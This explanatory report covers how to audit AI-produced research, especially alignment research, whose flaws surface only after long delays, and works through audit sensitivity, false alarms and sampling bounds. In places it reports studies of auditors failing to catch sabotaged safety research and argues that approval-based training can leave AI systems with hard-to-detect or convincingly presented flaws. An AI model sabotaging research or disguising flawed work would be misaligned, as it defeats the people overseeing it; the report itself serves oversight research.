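# Auditing AI-produced research when its quality shows only after long delays

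## Why the quality of research shows late, and what an audit budget must do about it

Auditing AI-produced research means having human experts examine some of it to learn whether it is sound. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, now write experiment code, run the experiments and draft the conclusions. Some of this work concerns the safety of AI itself, including alignment research, which roughly means trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and measuring whether they do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions agents that optimise models against alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour. Agents can produce such research faster than experts can read it, so the experts have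 to choose what to check.

Mistakes in research often surface weeks or years later, when somebody tries to use the result. This delay makes it harder to choose what to audit.

In this report, an *output* is one finished piece of AI-produced research, such as an experiment with its report and conclusion. A *flaw* is an error, accidental or deliberate, that makes the output's main conclusion wrong or worthless, so a typo or a repairable gap in an argument does not count. An *audit* is an expert's close examination of one output for flaws, and the *audit budget* is the number of expert hours available for audits in a given period. *Late evidence* is information about an output's quality that appears only after the output is finished, through replication, follow-up work or use. The *delay* is the time from when the output is finished to when that evidence appears.

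### Two verdicts on the same output

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a chatbot less likely to deceive its users. An expert can audit the report the same week by reading the code, rerunning part of the experiment, and checking whether the test questions measure deception. A day of this is enough to reach a judgement, but the expert may miss a flaw or reject a sound result because it looks odd. An audit's *sensitivity* is the probability that it finds a flaw that is present. Its *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it reports a flaw in a sound output.

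Some weeks later another team applies the method to a different model, and deception does not fall. This late evidence usually deserves more trust than the auditor's first judgement because it does not depend on the original report. It can still mislead, since the second team may have made its own mistake, or the method may work on only one kind of model. But an expert who reads the report knowing about the failed replication knows where to look, and will probably find a flaw that a first reading would have missed. By then, other people or agents may have spent weeks building on the result.

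### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

The length of the delay depends a good deal on the kind of work. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good.

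Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can easily recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes the photograph show one. The worrying cases are fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise. One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and physicists gave it up only after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

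Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely give a deployed system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Research on making models more capable doesn't have this problem, since a developer who wants a model to do better on a programming test can train it, run the test and read the score. Alignment researchers therefore study proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker and safer models, and probes that read a model's internal activity. A proxy result may be perfectly reproducible and still have little bearing on the deployed system, and deciding how much bearing it has is a fuzzy judgement.

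Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy choices. An agent that red-teams a model (attacks it to provoke bad behaviour) has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. A bad choice on any of these can ruin the conclusion even if the code runs without error.

This argument does not rest on measurements, and Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate what share of alignment research is fuzzy. Plenty of it resembles ordinary experimental science, where replication has a decent record of catching mistakes. An audit budget will therefore have to cover both kinds of work. A bug may surface the next day, when another agent reuses the code, but a misreading of a proxy may stay hidden until deployment. According to the same paper, alignment lacks the safe feedback loops that other fields use to correct such misreadings.

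Even checking a proof takes some human judgment. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, but a person still has to judge whether the statement typed into Lean is the theorem the mathematicians meant. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand, reviewed the translations, and then used AI models to search them for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, mostly a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

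### How long science takes to find its mistakes

Retraction Watch, a news site that follows withdrawn research, describes two retractions from 2026 in its round-up *‘Give this paper a good review’*. An education journal published an editorial in May, and the publisher retracted it on 12 November, about six months later. A medical ethics journal took about eight months, from September to late May, to retract a paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry. The problems in both cases included references to works that do not exist. Such a defect is about as clear-cut as any in research, since anyone with a library catalogue can check for it, yet the formal verdict took half a year or more.

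Disputed findings can take longer. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) noted that the so-called Sodom comet paper would be retracted two years after an editor's note acknowledged concerns about it. In an extreme case, a mathematician withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022). Readers keep using a paper in the meantime. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 article that was cited hundreds of times before it was retracted the following year.

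No single case here gives an average lag, and averaging a collection of them would give a biased estimate, because a lag can be measured only after someone finds the flaw. Any such collection leaves out the flaws nobody has found yet, which may well be the ones that take longest to find.

Sound research also takes time to confirm. Peer review of a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. The magazine also described an attempt to speed up the process for AI-written answers, in which paid experts met at Harvard and graded for two days.

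### 722 manuscripts in one day

The clearest recent case of AI producing research faster than reviewers can check it comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing power as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

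Less than a day later, the company withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more, mostly to repair proofs or correct and clarify statements. Accounts differ on who caught the error after publication. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

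Lean proofs accompany about 42% of the main results and should settle them quickly if the formal statements match the original problems. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that they did. Little more was known by 29 November. Infobae, drawing largely on October reports, still counted three withdrawals, along with corrections to other papers whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to prove correct or correctable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs without Lean verification, which are more than half.

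It is tempting to divide 3 by 722 and conclude that 0.4% of the manuscripts were flawed. The quotient only counts the flaws that someone had found and judged beyond repair by a certain date. It would be equally wrong to count every mistake as a flaw. Checks with a reviewing tool called OSVerify turned up a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The company's internal review had missed all of them, and experts confirmed them, yet the main conclusions survived revision. Under the definition above, then, the eleven preprints had eleven mistakes or more and, as far as anyone knows, no flaws. (They may or may not belong to the October release.)

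Even a check with a clear pass or fail result can leave doubt for weeks, as happened with an earlier OpenAI result. On 8 September 2026 the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts that four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the text of the paper. Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, but not the one in the paper. The late evidence therefore revealed that the written argument lacked the guarantee readers thought it had, though it did not overturn the conclusion.

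Expert attention is the scarce input. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known geometry problem in May 2026, nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Giving each of October's 372 families a panel of nine would take more than 3,300 reviewer assignments. Many of the results surely need less than that, but the figure gives some sense of how far output outgrew the supply of specialists, which hardly changes in five months. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that reviewers under pressure to get through large quantities of AI-generated work become less likely to catch mistakes.

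Mathematics is a favourable case for catching errors, because it has formal proof checkers and a worldwide community eager to find mistakes. There is little reason to expect errors in a fuzzy result about a language model's honesty to surface sooner.

### Low stakes and high stakes

A long delay does little damage if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in *Low-stakes alignment*, an essay about training AI systems. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". We care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain it.

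In his formal version, *T* is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and *k* is the latency, meaning that a decision can benefit only from what people had learned *k* decisions earlier. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. The average loss per decision then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*, so a system that keeps learning for long enough does almost as well as an aligned one. But the system can do up to ρ*k* of damage before anyone retrains it, and the bound is meaningful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. This condition is harder to meet when delays are longer, which raises *k*, or when a single decision could be catastrophic, which makes ρ enormous.

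The distinction carries over to research. In a *low-stakes setting*, no single error is disastrous, and people can correct errors after they find them. In a *high-stakes setting*, a single undetected error can cause irreversible harm. The setting depends on how an output is used, so the same flawed report can be in either one. The report on the training method that reduces deception is in a low-stakes setting while it only influences which experiment comes next. It is in a high-stakes setting if a company releases a powerful model because of its findings.

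Christiano says explicitly that low stakes do not guarantee safety. A situation can also deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which humans understand.

### The running example

This example uses a hypothetical laboratory whose AI agents do safety research around the clock. All the figures in the table are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
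|---|---|
| Outputs completed | 200 a week |
| Audit budget | 60 expert hours a week |
| Length of one audit | 6 hours, hence 10 audits a week |
| Share of outputs that are flawed | 2% |
| Delay before late evidence arrives | 6 weeks |
| Sensitivity of an audit on arrival | 40% |
| Sensitivity once late evidence is in | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% |

For simplicity, the example assumes that late evidence arrives for every output after exactly six weeks, and that the false-alarm rate is the same early and late. Real delays would vary, and some outputs would never receive late evidence.

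Auditing all 200 outputs produced each week, at six expert hours each, would take 1,200 hours, or thirty people working forty hours each. The laboratory has the equivalent of one and a half full-time experts, who can audit one output in twenty.

Meanwhile the agents keep working. Before the first late evidence arrives they complete

200 outputs a week × 6 weeks = 1,200 outputs,

and at a flaw rate of 2% about

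1,200 × 0.02 = 24

of these are flawed. The backlog does not clear afterwards. From the seventh week on, late evidence comes in for 200 old outputs each week while the agents add 200 new ones, so at any moment some 1,200 outputs are still waiting for theirs. In Christiano's terms, if each output counts as one decision and correction has to wait for late evidence, *k* is about 1,200.

Twenty-four is the expected number of flawed outputs. If flaws were independent, the standard deviation would be √(1,200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.8, and the true count would usually lie between 14 and 34. But flaws probably aren't independent, because the agents share training data and methods, and later outputs build on earlier ones. The two OpenAI manuscripts, for example, failed because they built on another manuscript that contained a sign error. Clustering leaves the average at 24 but makes periods with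 very few or very many flaws more common.

*Exposure* is the number of flawed outputs relied on, or the harm they do, before their flaws come to light. If the laboratory uses every output immediately and audits nothing, about 24 flawed outputs are in use at any time with their flaws still unknown. The ten weekly audits can reduce that number and help estimate the 2%, which a real laboratory would not know. These two jobs compete for the same hours, because estimating the rate requires auditing typical outputs, most of which will be sound, while reducing exposure requires auditing the outputs most likely to be flawed. Timing matters for both jobs, since an expert who audits a flawed output on arrival has a 40% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 80% six weeks later. By then the agents have finished another 1,200 outputs, some of them built on the flawed one.

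## What an expert can find before the late evidence arrives

The running example assumes that 2% of outputs are flawed, and that an expert's audit on arrival catches 40% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Under these assumptions, only about 7.5% of the outputs the expert flags are flawed, compared with about 1.3% of those the expert passes.

### Most flags are false alarms

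Suppose experts audited 1,000 outputs. They would flag 8 of the 20 flawed ones, but also 98 of the 980 sound ones. The probability that a flagged output is flawed is therefore

0.02 × 0.40 / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.106 ≈ 7.5%.

More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The experts would also pass 894 outputs, 12 of them flawed, so passing an audit would lower the probability of a flaw only from 2% to 1.3%. With ten audits a week on randomly chosen outputs, the laboratory would see about one flag a week and catch a real flaw about once every three months.

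The same calculation is easier to remember in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 0.40 / 0.10 = 4, which raises the odds from 2:98 to 8:98. If an auditor flagged sound and flawed outputs equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the six-hour audit would not help tell them apart.

Any rule for allocating audits depends on both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Someone who estimates the flaw rate from random audits will see flags on 10.6% of outputs and has to work back to 2%. Flags are more reliable when the auditor picks suspicious outputs. If 20% of those were flawed, half of the flags would be right. Waiting for late evidence raises the assumed sensitivity from 40% to 80%, but in random audits only 14% of flags would then be right, because the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to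 1% while keeping the sensitivity at 40% would help far more, making 45% of those flags right.

Unfortunately an auditor cannot usually cut one rate and keep the other. A stricter auditor, who flags only blatant problems, raises fewer false alarms and misses more flaws. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off, and Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply it to people who check automated work. In its simplest form, the ability to tell flawed from sound work is a single number,

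*d′* = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The running example's auditor has a *d′* of about 1.03. Holding that ability fixed and changing only the auditor's strictness gives the following results, all on the assumed flaw rate of 2%.

| Auditor | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Flags per 1,000 outputs | Flags that are right |
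|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 10% | 12 | 17% |
| As assumed | 10% | 40% | 106 | 7.5% |
| Lenient about what counts as suspicious | 25% | 64% | 258 | 5% |

Which row is best depends on what happens after an output is flagged. If the laboratory only does a cheap rerun of the experiment, the last row is acceptable. If it stops a promising line of work, the 245 sound outputs flagged in that row are a serious problem.

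### Planting errors to measure auditors

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which outputs are flawed, so the usual solution is to plant errors and count how many the checkers find. Software testers do this with deliberate bugs, and nuclear operators with simulated emergencies.

Medical journals tested peer reviewers long before AI wrote papers by sending them manuscripts with errors inserted. Reviewers missed most of the errors in two 1998 studies, one led by Fiona Godlee and the other by William Baxt, and in a 2008 study led by Sara Schroter. These results are a historical benchmark for careful human reading, but they don't carry over directly to an auditor who can open the code, read the logs and question a language model about both.

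In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested auditors who could do those things. DiscoveryAgent is an AI research system that records every step it takes. The experiment used a paper that AI agents had written about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers drew up 75 alterations, with help from language models, that misrepresented what the code or the logs contained. They discarded the easy ones, the duplicates and the nearly impossible ones, and inserted the remaining 36.

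Eight machine-learning researchers then had one hour each to find errors. Four, chosen at random, got the paper and the code and were not allowed to use AI tools. The other four also got the full research record and "audit agents", language models that answer questions about that record and point to the relevant files. The reviewers with audit agents found 3.50 of the planted errors on average, while those without found 0.25, meaning one of the four found one error and the other three found none.

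The difference is large, but the trial cannot show what caused it. One group had AI and the complete record, while the other had neither, so an ordinary chatbot without the record might have produced some of the gain. Each group also had only four people, and Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

Even the better group found less than 10% of the 36 errors. At that rate, an output with a single error of this kind would probably pass a one-hour review. An audit in the running example lasts six hours, which should help, though nobody has measured by how much. But an auditor needs to find only one serious error to reject an output, so a reviewer who found 3 of the 36 might well have reached the right verdict on the paper.

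The trial gives no false-alarm rate because every participant read the same corrupted paper. Of the 33 problems reported by the group with audit agents, 19 matched none of the planted errors. Some may have been false alarms, and others may have been real weaknesses that the AI itself had introduced. In one session, an audit agent complained about the statistics and withdrew the complaint after the participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it, so a user who knew less would have been left with a false alarm.

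Queen and colleagues also tested language models as checkers without human help. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them. The best model scored 0.965 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of altered claims found with the share of flags that were right. The same model scored 0.268 when it had only the written report and not the research record.

The score is high partly because half of the claims were false. If the model found 96.5% of the altered claims and 96.5% of its flags were right, its false-alarm rate would be 3.5%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 36% of its flags would be right if only 2% of claims were false. That would still be much better than the expert in the running example, but these alterations were contradictions between a claim and a file, which a checker can find well when it has the right file. A checker can't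 use the same method to decide whether a test of honesty measures honesty, because no file contains the answer.

A laboratory could plant errors in its own outputs to measure how well its auditors perform, but full-length tests would take a lot of expert time. For the laboratory in the running example, testing 100 flawed and 100 sound cases at six hours each would take 1,200 expert hours, which is all its auditing time for twenty weeks. It would then know the sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points and the false-alarm rate to within about 6. If the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 16%, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 17% down to 5%.

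### Reviews of flaws that nobody planted

Planted errors may differ from those that AI systems make on their own. For example, when DiscoveryAgent studied immune cells, it grouped genes into evolutionary families by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as relatives. The mistake undermined the conclusion of that round of research, and an audit found it only afterwards. A biologist would immediately see that the grouping makes no sense after checking how the code defined a family, but not before.

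In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of expert reviews of AI-produced research. Their automated system wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours. Over about three weeks, 55 volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 of these papers. The reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, experiment logs and raw results.

The reviewers recorded integrity problems, such as invented citations or results that nobody could trace to an experiment, in 47 reviews covering 39 papers, or 28% of the papers reviewed. A language model that read the reviews using a broader definition found such problems described in 124 of the 282 reviews. The counts differ mainly because reviewers treated many poorly designed comparisons as ordinary weaknesses rather than integrity problems. Neither figure is a flaw rate in the sense used here, because a paper's conclusion can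 be correct despite a false citation, or worthless even when its records are clean.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the most serious failures are "reliably caught". Their evidence is that when reviewers described a method missing from the code, for example, they recorded a formal violation in 20 of 22 cases. That rate measures how seriously reviewers took a problem once they had seen it. Sensitivity also depends on how many such problems no reviewer saw, which nobody knows. The reviewers also chose which papers they reviewed, and they were more confident when giving low ratings than high ones. That confidence may be justified, because one serious error can be enough to discredit a paper, whereas showing that a paper is sound takes more than one observation.

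An auditor may also be unable to decide. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They compared records from XCIENTIST, their research system that stores the source, code and experiment behind each claim, with those from three other systems on three research tasks. For each claim, an automated audit with a fixed budget checked up to three things: whether the cited source supports the idea, whether the code that ran matches the described method, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. The second check matters because agents change their plans. In one traffic-forecasting run, XCIENTIST was supposed to add a correction to an existing model, but its first attempt replaced the model.

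The audit could not settle 7.2% of the records from XCIENTIST, against 41.8% to 58.6% for the other systems. When a stronger model with web access spent longer on the 172 unsettled records from the other systems, it found support for 113, found a mismatch in 34 and could not settle the remaining 25. An auditor who flagged all 172 would have raised at least 113 false alarms, while one who passed them all would have missed the 34 mismatches. With better records, auditors face this choice less often.

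The comparison concerns how easily someone can check a claim, and Wang and colleagues do not present it as a test of whether the research is correct. Each system made its own claims, and some may have been easier to document than others. The people who built one of the systems also designed the audit. Human reviewers examined only 20 records and changed 6 of the automated labels, partly because they found evidence that was not in the automated audit.

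In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had human experts judge a mixture of sound and flawed research whose true status was known, which none of these three projects did. The auditors, who had AI assistance and 90 minutes per project, separated sound from corrupted safety research little better than chance. Their AUROC (the probability that a corrupted project draws more suspicion than a sound one) was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The running example's auditor would have an AUROC of about 0.77, so its assumed rates may be generous.

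### The flaws that survive training

Sensitivity also depends on which flaws are left to find. Developers train many AI systems to produce work that people rate highly. An error lowers the rating only if a reviewer notices it, so the system learns to avoid only the kinds of error that reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will therefore be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

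Suppose half of the flaws in the running example are obvious, and reviewers have a 70% chance of catching each one. The other half are subtle, and reviewers have a 10% chance of catching each of those, so the average is still 40%. Suppose also that training removes flaws in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, and that an output without its flaw is sound. Among 1,000 outputs, training then reduces the obvious flaws from 10 to 3 and the subtle ones from 10 to 9.

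The research has improved, with flawed outputs falling from 20 to 12. But the auditors' sensitivity has fallen from 40% to 25%, although their skill has not changed, so the flaws they miss have fallen only from 12 to 9. Only about 3% of their flags are now right. A laboratory that still assumed 40% sensitivity would see fewer confirmed flaws and conclude that its research was better than it is.

Training could also turn obvious flaws into subtle ones if the system learned to present bad work more convincingly, and experts might then miss more flaws. Bowkis and colleagues argue this point without measuring it, and the strength of their argument depends on what the raters reward. Training a system on whether its code passes good tests, or whether its predictions come true, puts much less pressure on it to please a reader. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human scientists also write for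 approval, but they expect the pressure on AI systems to be stronger.

The paper adds that AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't make and therefore don't look for. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's subject to the model being tested, which could change the model's behaviour. Correcting this takes a second, but a reviewer trained on human research has little reason to check file names for this problem.

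Testing auditors with planted errors can overestimate their sensitivity. The alterations in the DiscoveryAgent trial had never gone through training that rewards whatever reviewers approve, so they may have been easier to catch than flaws that survive such training. Real flaws that auditors missed and late evidence exposed would be more representative test cases, but they take weeks or months to collect.

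### Tools that wear away the skill of their users

The DiscoveryAgent trial suggests that experts should audit with AI tools whenever they can, but Gan and Gan point out a long-term drawback. While an automated checker works well, it catches most errors, so extra human skill prevents few more. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will therefore pay for less practice, and its experts' skill will fade. The organisation may foresee this and accept it in exchange for cheaper checking, but it will have less skill to fall back on when the checker fails or is given work it was not designed for.

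In one simulation, an organisation bears all the losses from its errors and chooses how much practice to support. With a mediocre checker, it detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, it detects 99.3% but gives up routine practice, and its detection rate falls to 21.5% when the checker fails. People with no specialised training would detect about 12.6%. Retraining starts immediately, and after ten periods the detection rate is back above 70%.

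These percentages come from a model with chosen parameters, so they don't measure how fast a real auditor's skill fades. The mechanism also requires that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other, but some tools make expertise more valuable. For example, the DiscoveryAgent participant knew enough to overrule an audit agent.

Evidence from medicine and aviation suggests that experts may lose skills they don't use regularly. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Lost skill could explain the fall, but so could a change in patients or effort. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flight experience did. US rules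 require licensed nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status.

An audit programme could borrow that idea and require every auditor to do some audits without AI help. If one of the laboratory's ten weekly audits were unaided, it would use 6 of the 60 expert hours, but the unaided expert would probably miss flaws that a tool would have detected that week. Gan and Gan also suggest regularly testing people without the checker, and testing the checker alone on new work, since a drop in its score can show that it has stopped working before anyone declares a failure.

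### What a second audit adds

A laboratory that distrusts one expert can ask another. If the two make their mistakes independently, the running example's rates combine as follows.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 40% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Two audits, flag if either expert objects | 64% | 19% | 6.4% |
| Two audits, flag only if both object | 16% | 1% | 25% |

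The last rule adds only about one audit a week, because only outputs that fail the first audit need a second one. It clears most of the false alarms, but also 60% of the real flaws that the first expert found. The second rule finds more flaws per output but not per hour, because a first audit of a new output has a 0.8% chance of finding a flaw, whereas a second audit of the same output adds only 0.48 percentage points. The laboratory would therefore find more flaws by auditing new outputs. A second audit makes more sense for an output whose failure would overturn a decision based on it.

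All of this assumes that experts miss flaws independently, but experts who trained in the same field tend to overlook the same things. Bowkis and colleagues list such shared biases as one reason errors in a body of research are correlated. Under the earlier split into obvious and subtle flaws, before any training has removed some of them, two experts together would find 91% of the obvious flaws and 19% of the subtle ones. That is 55% overall, instead of the 64% expected if they were independent. A third expert would bring the total to 62% instead of 78%. Later audits add less because the first has already found most of the obvious flaws, and they mainly find the same ones again.

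Shared habits also weaken the stricter rule of requiring both experts to object. If a sound result looks odd to one expert, it will often look odd to the next. Suppose the second expert repeats half of the first one's false alarms. They would then jointly flag 5% of sound outputs instead of 1%. Only about 9% of their joint flags would be right, even though they would also agree on more of the real flaws.

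The FARS reviews give some idea of how much reviewers differ. Among the 95 papers with at least two reviews, the reviewers gave identical overall ratings to 28%, and for 4% their ratings were as far apart as a strong reject and an acceptable paper. For at least 31 of the 39 papers with a recorded integrity problem, only one reviewer recorded it, although some of those papers had only one reviewer. Reviewers may disagree because they notice different flaws, which would make a second audit valuable, but the disagreement could equally be noise. We can't tell which without knowing which papers were flawed.

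A laboratory can make the second audit less dependent on the first by hiding the first verdict from the second auditor and changing the method. For the report on the training method that reduces deception, one expert might rerun the experiment while another, who has not seen the results, judges whether the test questions measure deception. If both experts instead rely on the same faulty test questions without examining them, their agreement adds little evidence.

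## What a random sample of audits can establish

A laboratory can audit an output a second time to learn more about it, or audit a random sample to learn about outputs that nobody has examined. The sample can put an upper bound on the flaw rate among all the outputs it was drawn from, but at ten audits a week that bound stays high for months.

### The chance of finding a flaw

Call the flaw rate *p* and the sensitivity *s*. An audit of a randomly chosen output finds a flaw with probability *ps* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. If the audits are independent, all *n* of them find nothing with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one flaw is

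1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

Under the running example's assumptions, the chance that a single audit finds a flaw, *ps*, is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. The experts do 60 audits over six weeks, so their chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.992⁶⁰, or about 38%. About 24 of the 1,200 outputs from those weeks are flawed, and more likely than not the experts will find none of them.

The formula is standard in veterinary medicine, where inspectors test a sample of animals to judge whether a herd or country is free of an infection (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses a simpler version to plan a different kind of audit, in which examiners question the people responsible for a piece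 of research to see whether they understand it. If 5% of such audits would end in failure, the chance of finding at least one failure is 50% with 14 randomly chosen audits, 90% with 45 and 99% with 90.

The formula reproduces these numbers with *p* = 0.05 and *s* = 1. Sensitivity is set to 1 because the 5% is the share of audits that end in failure, which already excludes flaws the examiners miss. A laboratory that starts from the share of flawed outputs has to include sensitivity. If 5% of its outputs are flawed and sensitivity is 40%, it needs 114 audits instead of 45. The table shows how many random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one flaw.

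| Share of outputs that are flawed | Audits needed at 100% sensitivity | Audits needed at 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 22 |
| 10% | 22 | 57 |
| 5% | 45 | 114 |
| 2% | 114 | 287 |

Plant inspectors have had tables of these sample sizes for years. The International Plant Protection Convention sets rules for checking shipments for pests, and its *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) lists sample sizes by the infestation rate multiplied by the chance that an inspector notices an infested unit. For a 90% chance of detecting an infestation in a large shipment, it gives 45 units when that product is 5% and 114 when it is 2%.

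Bodkin and colleagues mainly want to catch a systematic loss of understanding, and random audits work well for that. If 25% of audits would fail, 17 audits per quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. When the failure rate is low, they advise auditors to follow risk cues as well as sampling at random. The running example has a low failure rate, and its 287 audits would take 29 weeks.

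### How high the flaw rate could still be

Suppose the experts finish 60 audits and confirm no flaw. This result is usually reported as a 95% upper bound, the flaw rate at which 60 audits would confirm no flaw only one time in twenty. If *p* is the flaw rate and *s* is the audits' sensitivity, setting (1 − *ps*)⁶⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *ps* ≈ 4.9%. The upper bound on the flaw rate is therefore about 5% if the auditors catch every flaw, and about 12% (4.9% / 0.40) if they catch 40% of them.

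A quick approximation is to divide 3 by *ns*. Sixty audits at 40% sensitivity are worth about 24 perfect ones, and 3/24 is 12.5%.

A flaw rate of 12% would mean about 146 flawed outputs among the 1,200, six times the assumed number. The clean sample is also weak evidence against lower rates. It would occur 62% of the time if 2% of outputs were flawed, and 30% of the time if 5% were. To lower the bound to 2%, the laboratory would need 373 clean audits, which would take more than 37 weeks. If the experts found one flaw in their 60 audits, the bound would rise to about 19%.

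The chance that the flaw rate is below 12% depends on both the audit results and which rates the laboratory thought plausible before it started, so the bound doesn't mean that this chance is 95%. Veterinary authorities often calculate such a probability in an exercise that Meletis and colleagues describe as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". They combine the test results with a prior estimate to get a probability that the country is free of the infection.

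"Clean" also needs a careful definition, because a sample with no flags at all is very unlikely. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, 60 audits of mostly sound outputs produce about six false alarms. Veterinary authorities handle this problem by investigating every positive test until they have confirmed or refuted it, but a research laboratory often can't confirm or refute a flag until late evidence arrives. If it counts only the flags that a second, independent expert confirms, sensitivity falls to 16%, and the bound after 60 clean audits rises from 12% to 30%. The *s* in the formula therefore has to be the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including how the laboratory handles flags.

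### When the bound is too optimistic

The PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees companies' financial auditors, distinguishes two risks in its audit-sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample differs from the whole. Nonsampling risk includes the chance that an auditor examines an item and misses the error in it. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

Nobody knows the sensitivity exactly. If it were 30% instead of 40%, the bound after 60 clean audits would be 16%, and if it were 50%, the bound would be 10%. The type of flaw matters even more. For subtle flaws that auditors catch only 10% of the time, 60 clean audits are compatible with flaws in almost half of all outputs. The sample gives no information about flaws that no auditor could yet see.

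The bound also applies only to the outputs from which the sample came. If the laboratory replaces the model behind its agents after week four, the first 40 audits describe a system it no longer uses. If the remaining 20 audits find no problems, they give a bound of about 35% for the new system. The IPPC has a similar rule for shipments. Inspectors should divide them into lots, each with a single origin, grower and treatment, because a sample from mixed goods may not support any statistical conclusion.

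The selection has to be truly random. IPPC warns that haphazard picking, which may feel random, is open to unconscious bias, and says that no confidence level can follow from such a sample, although PCAOB accepts it as a way to get a representative sample. Drawing at random takes a laboratory no extra work, since its outputs are already in a database and a computer can draw the numbers. Sticking to the draw is harder. Bodkin and colleagues propose letting auditors drop a candidate after a preliminary look, unless a random draw selected it.

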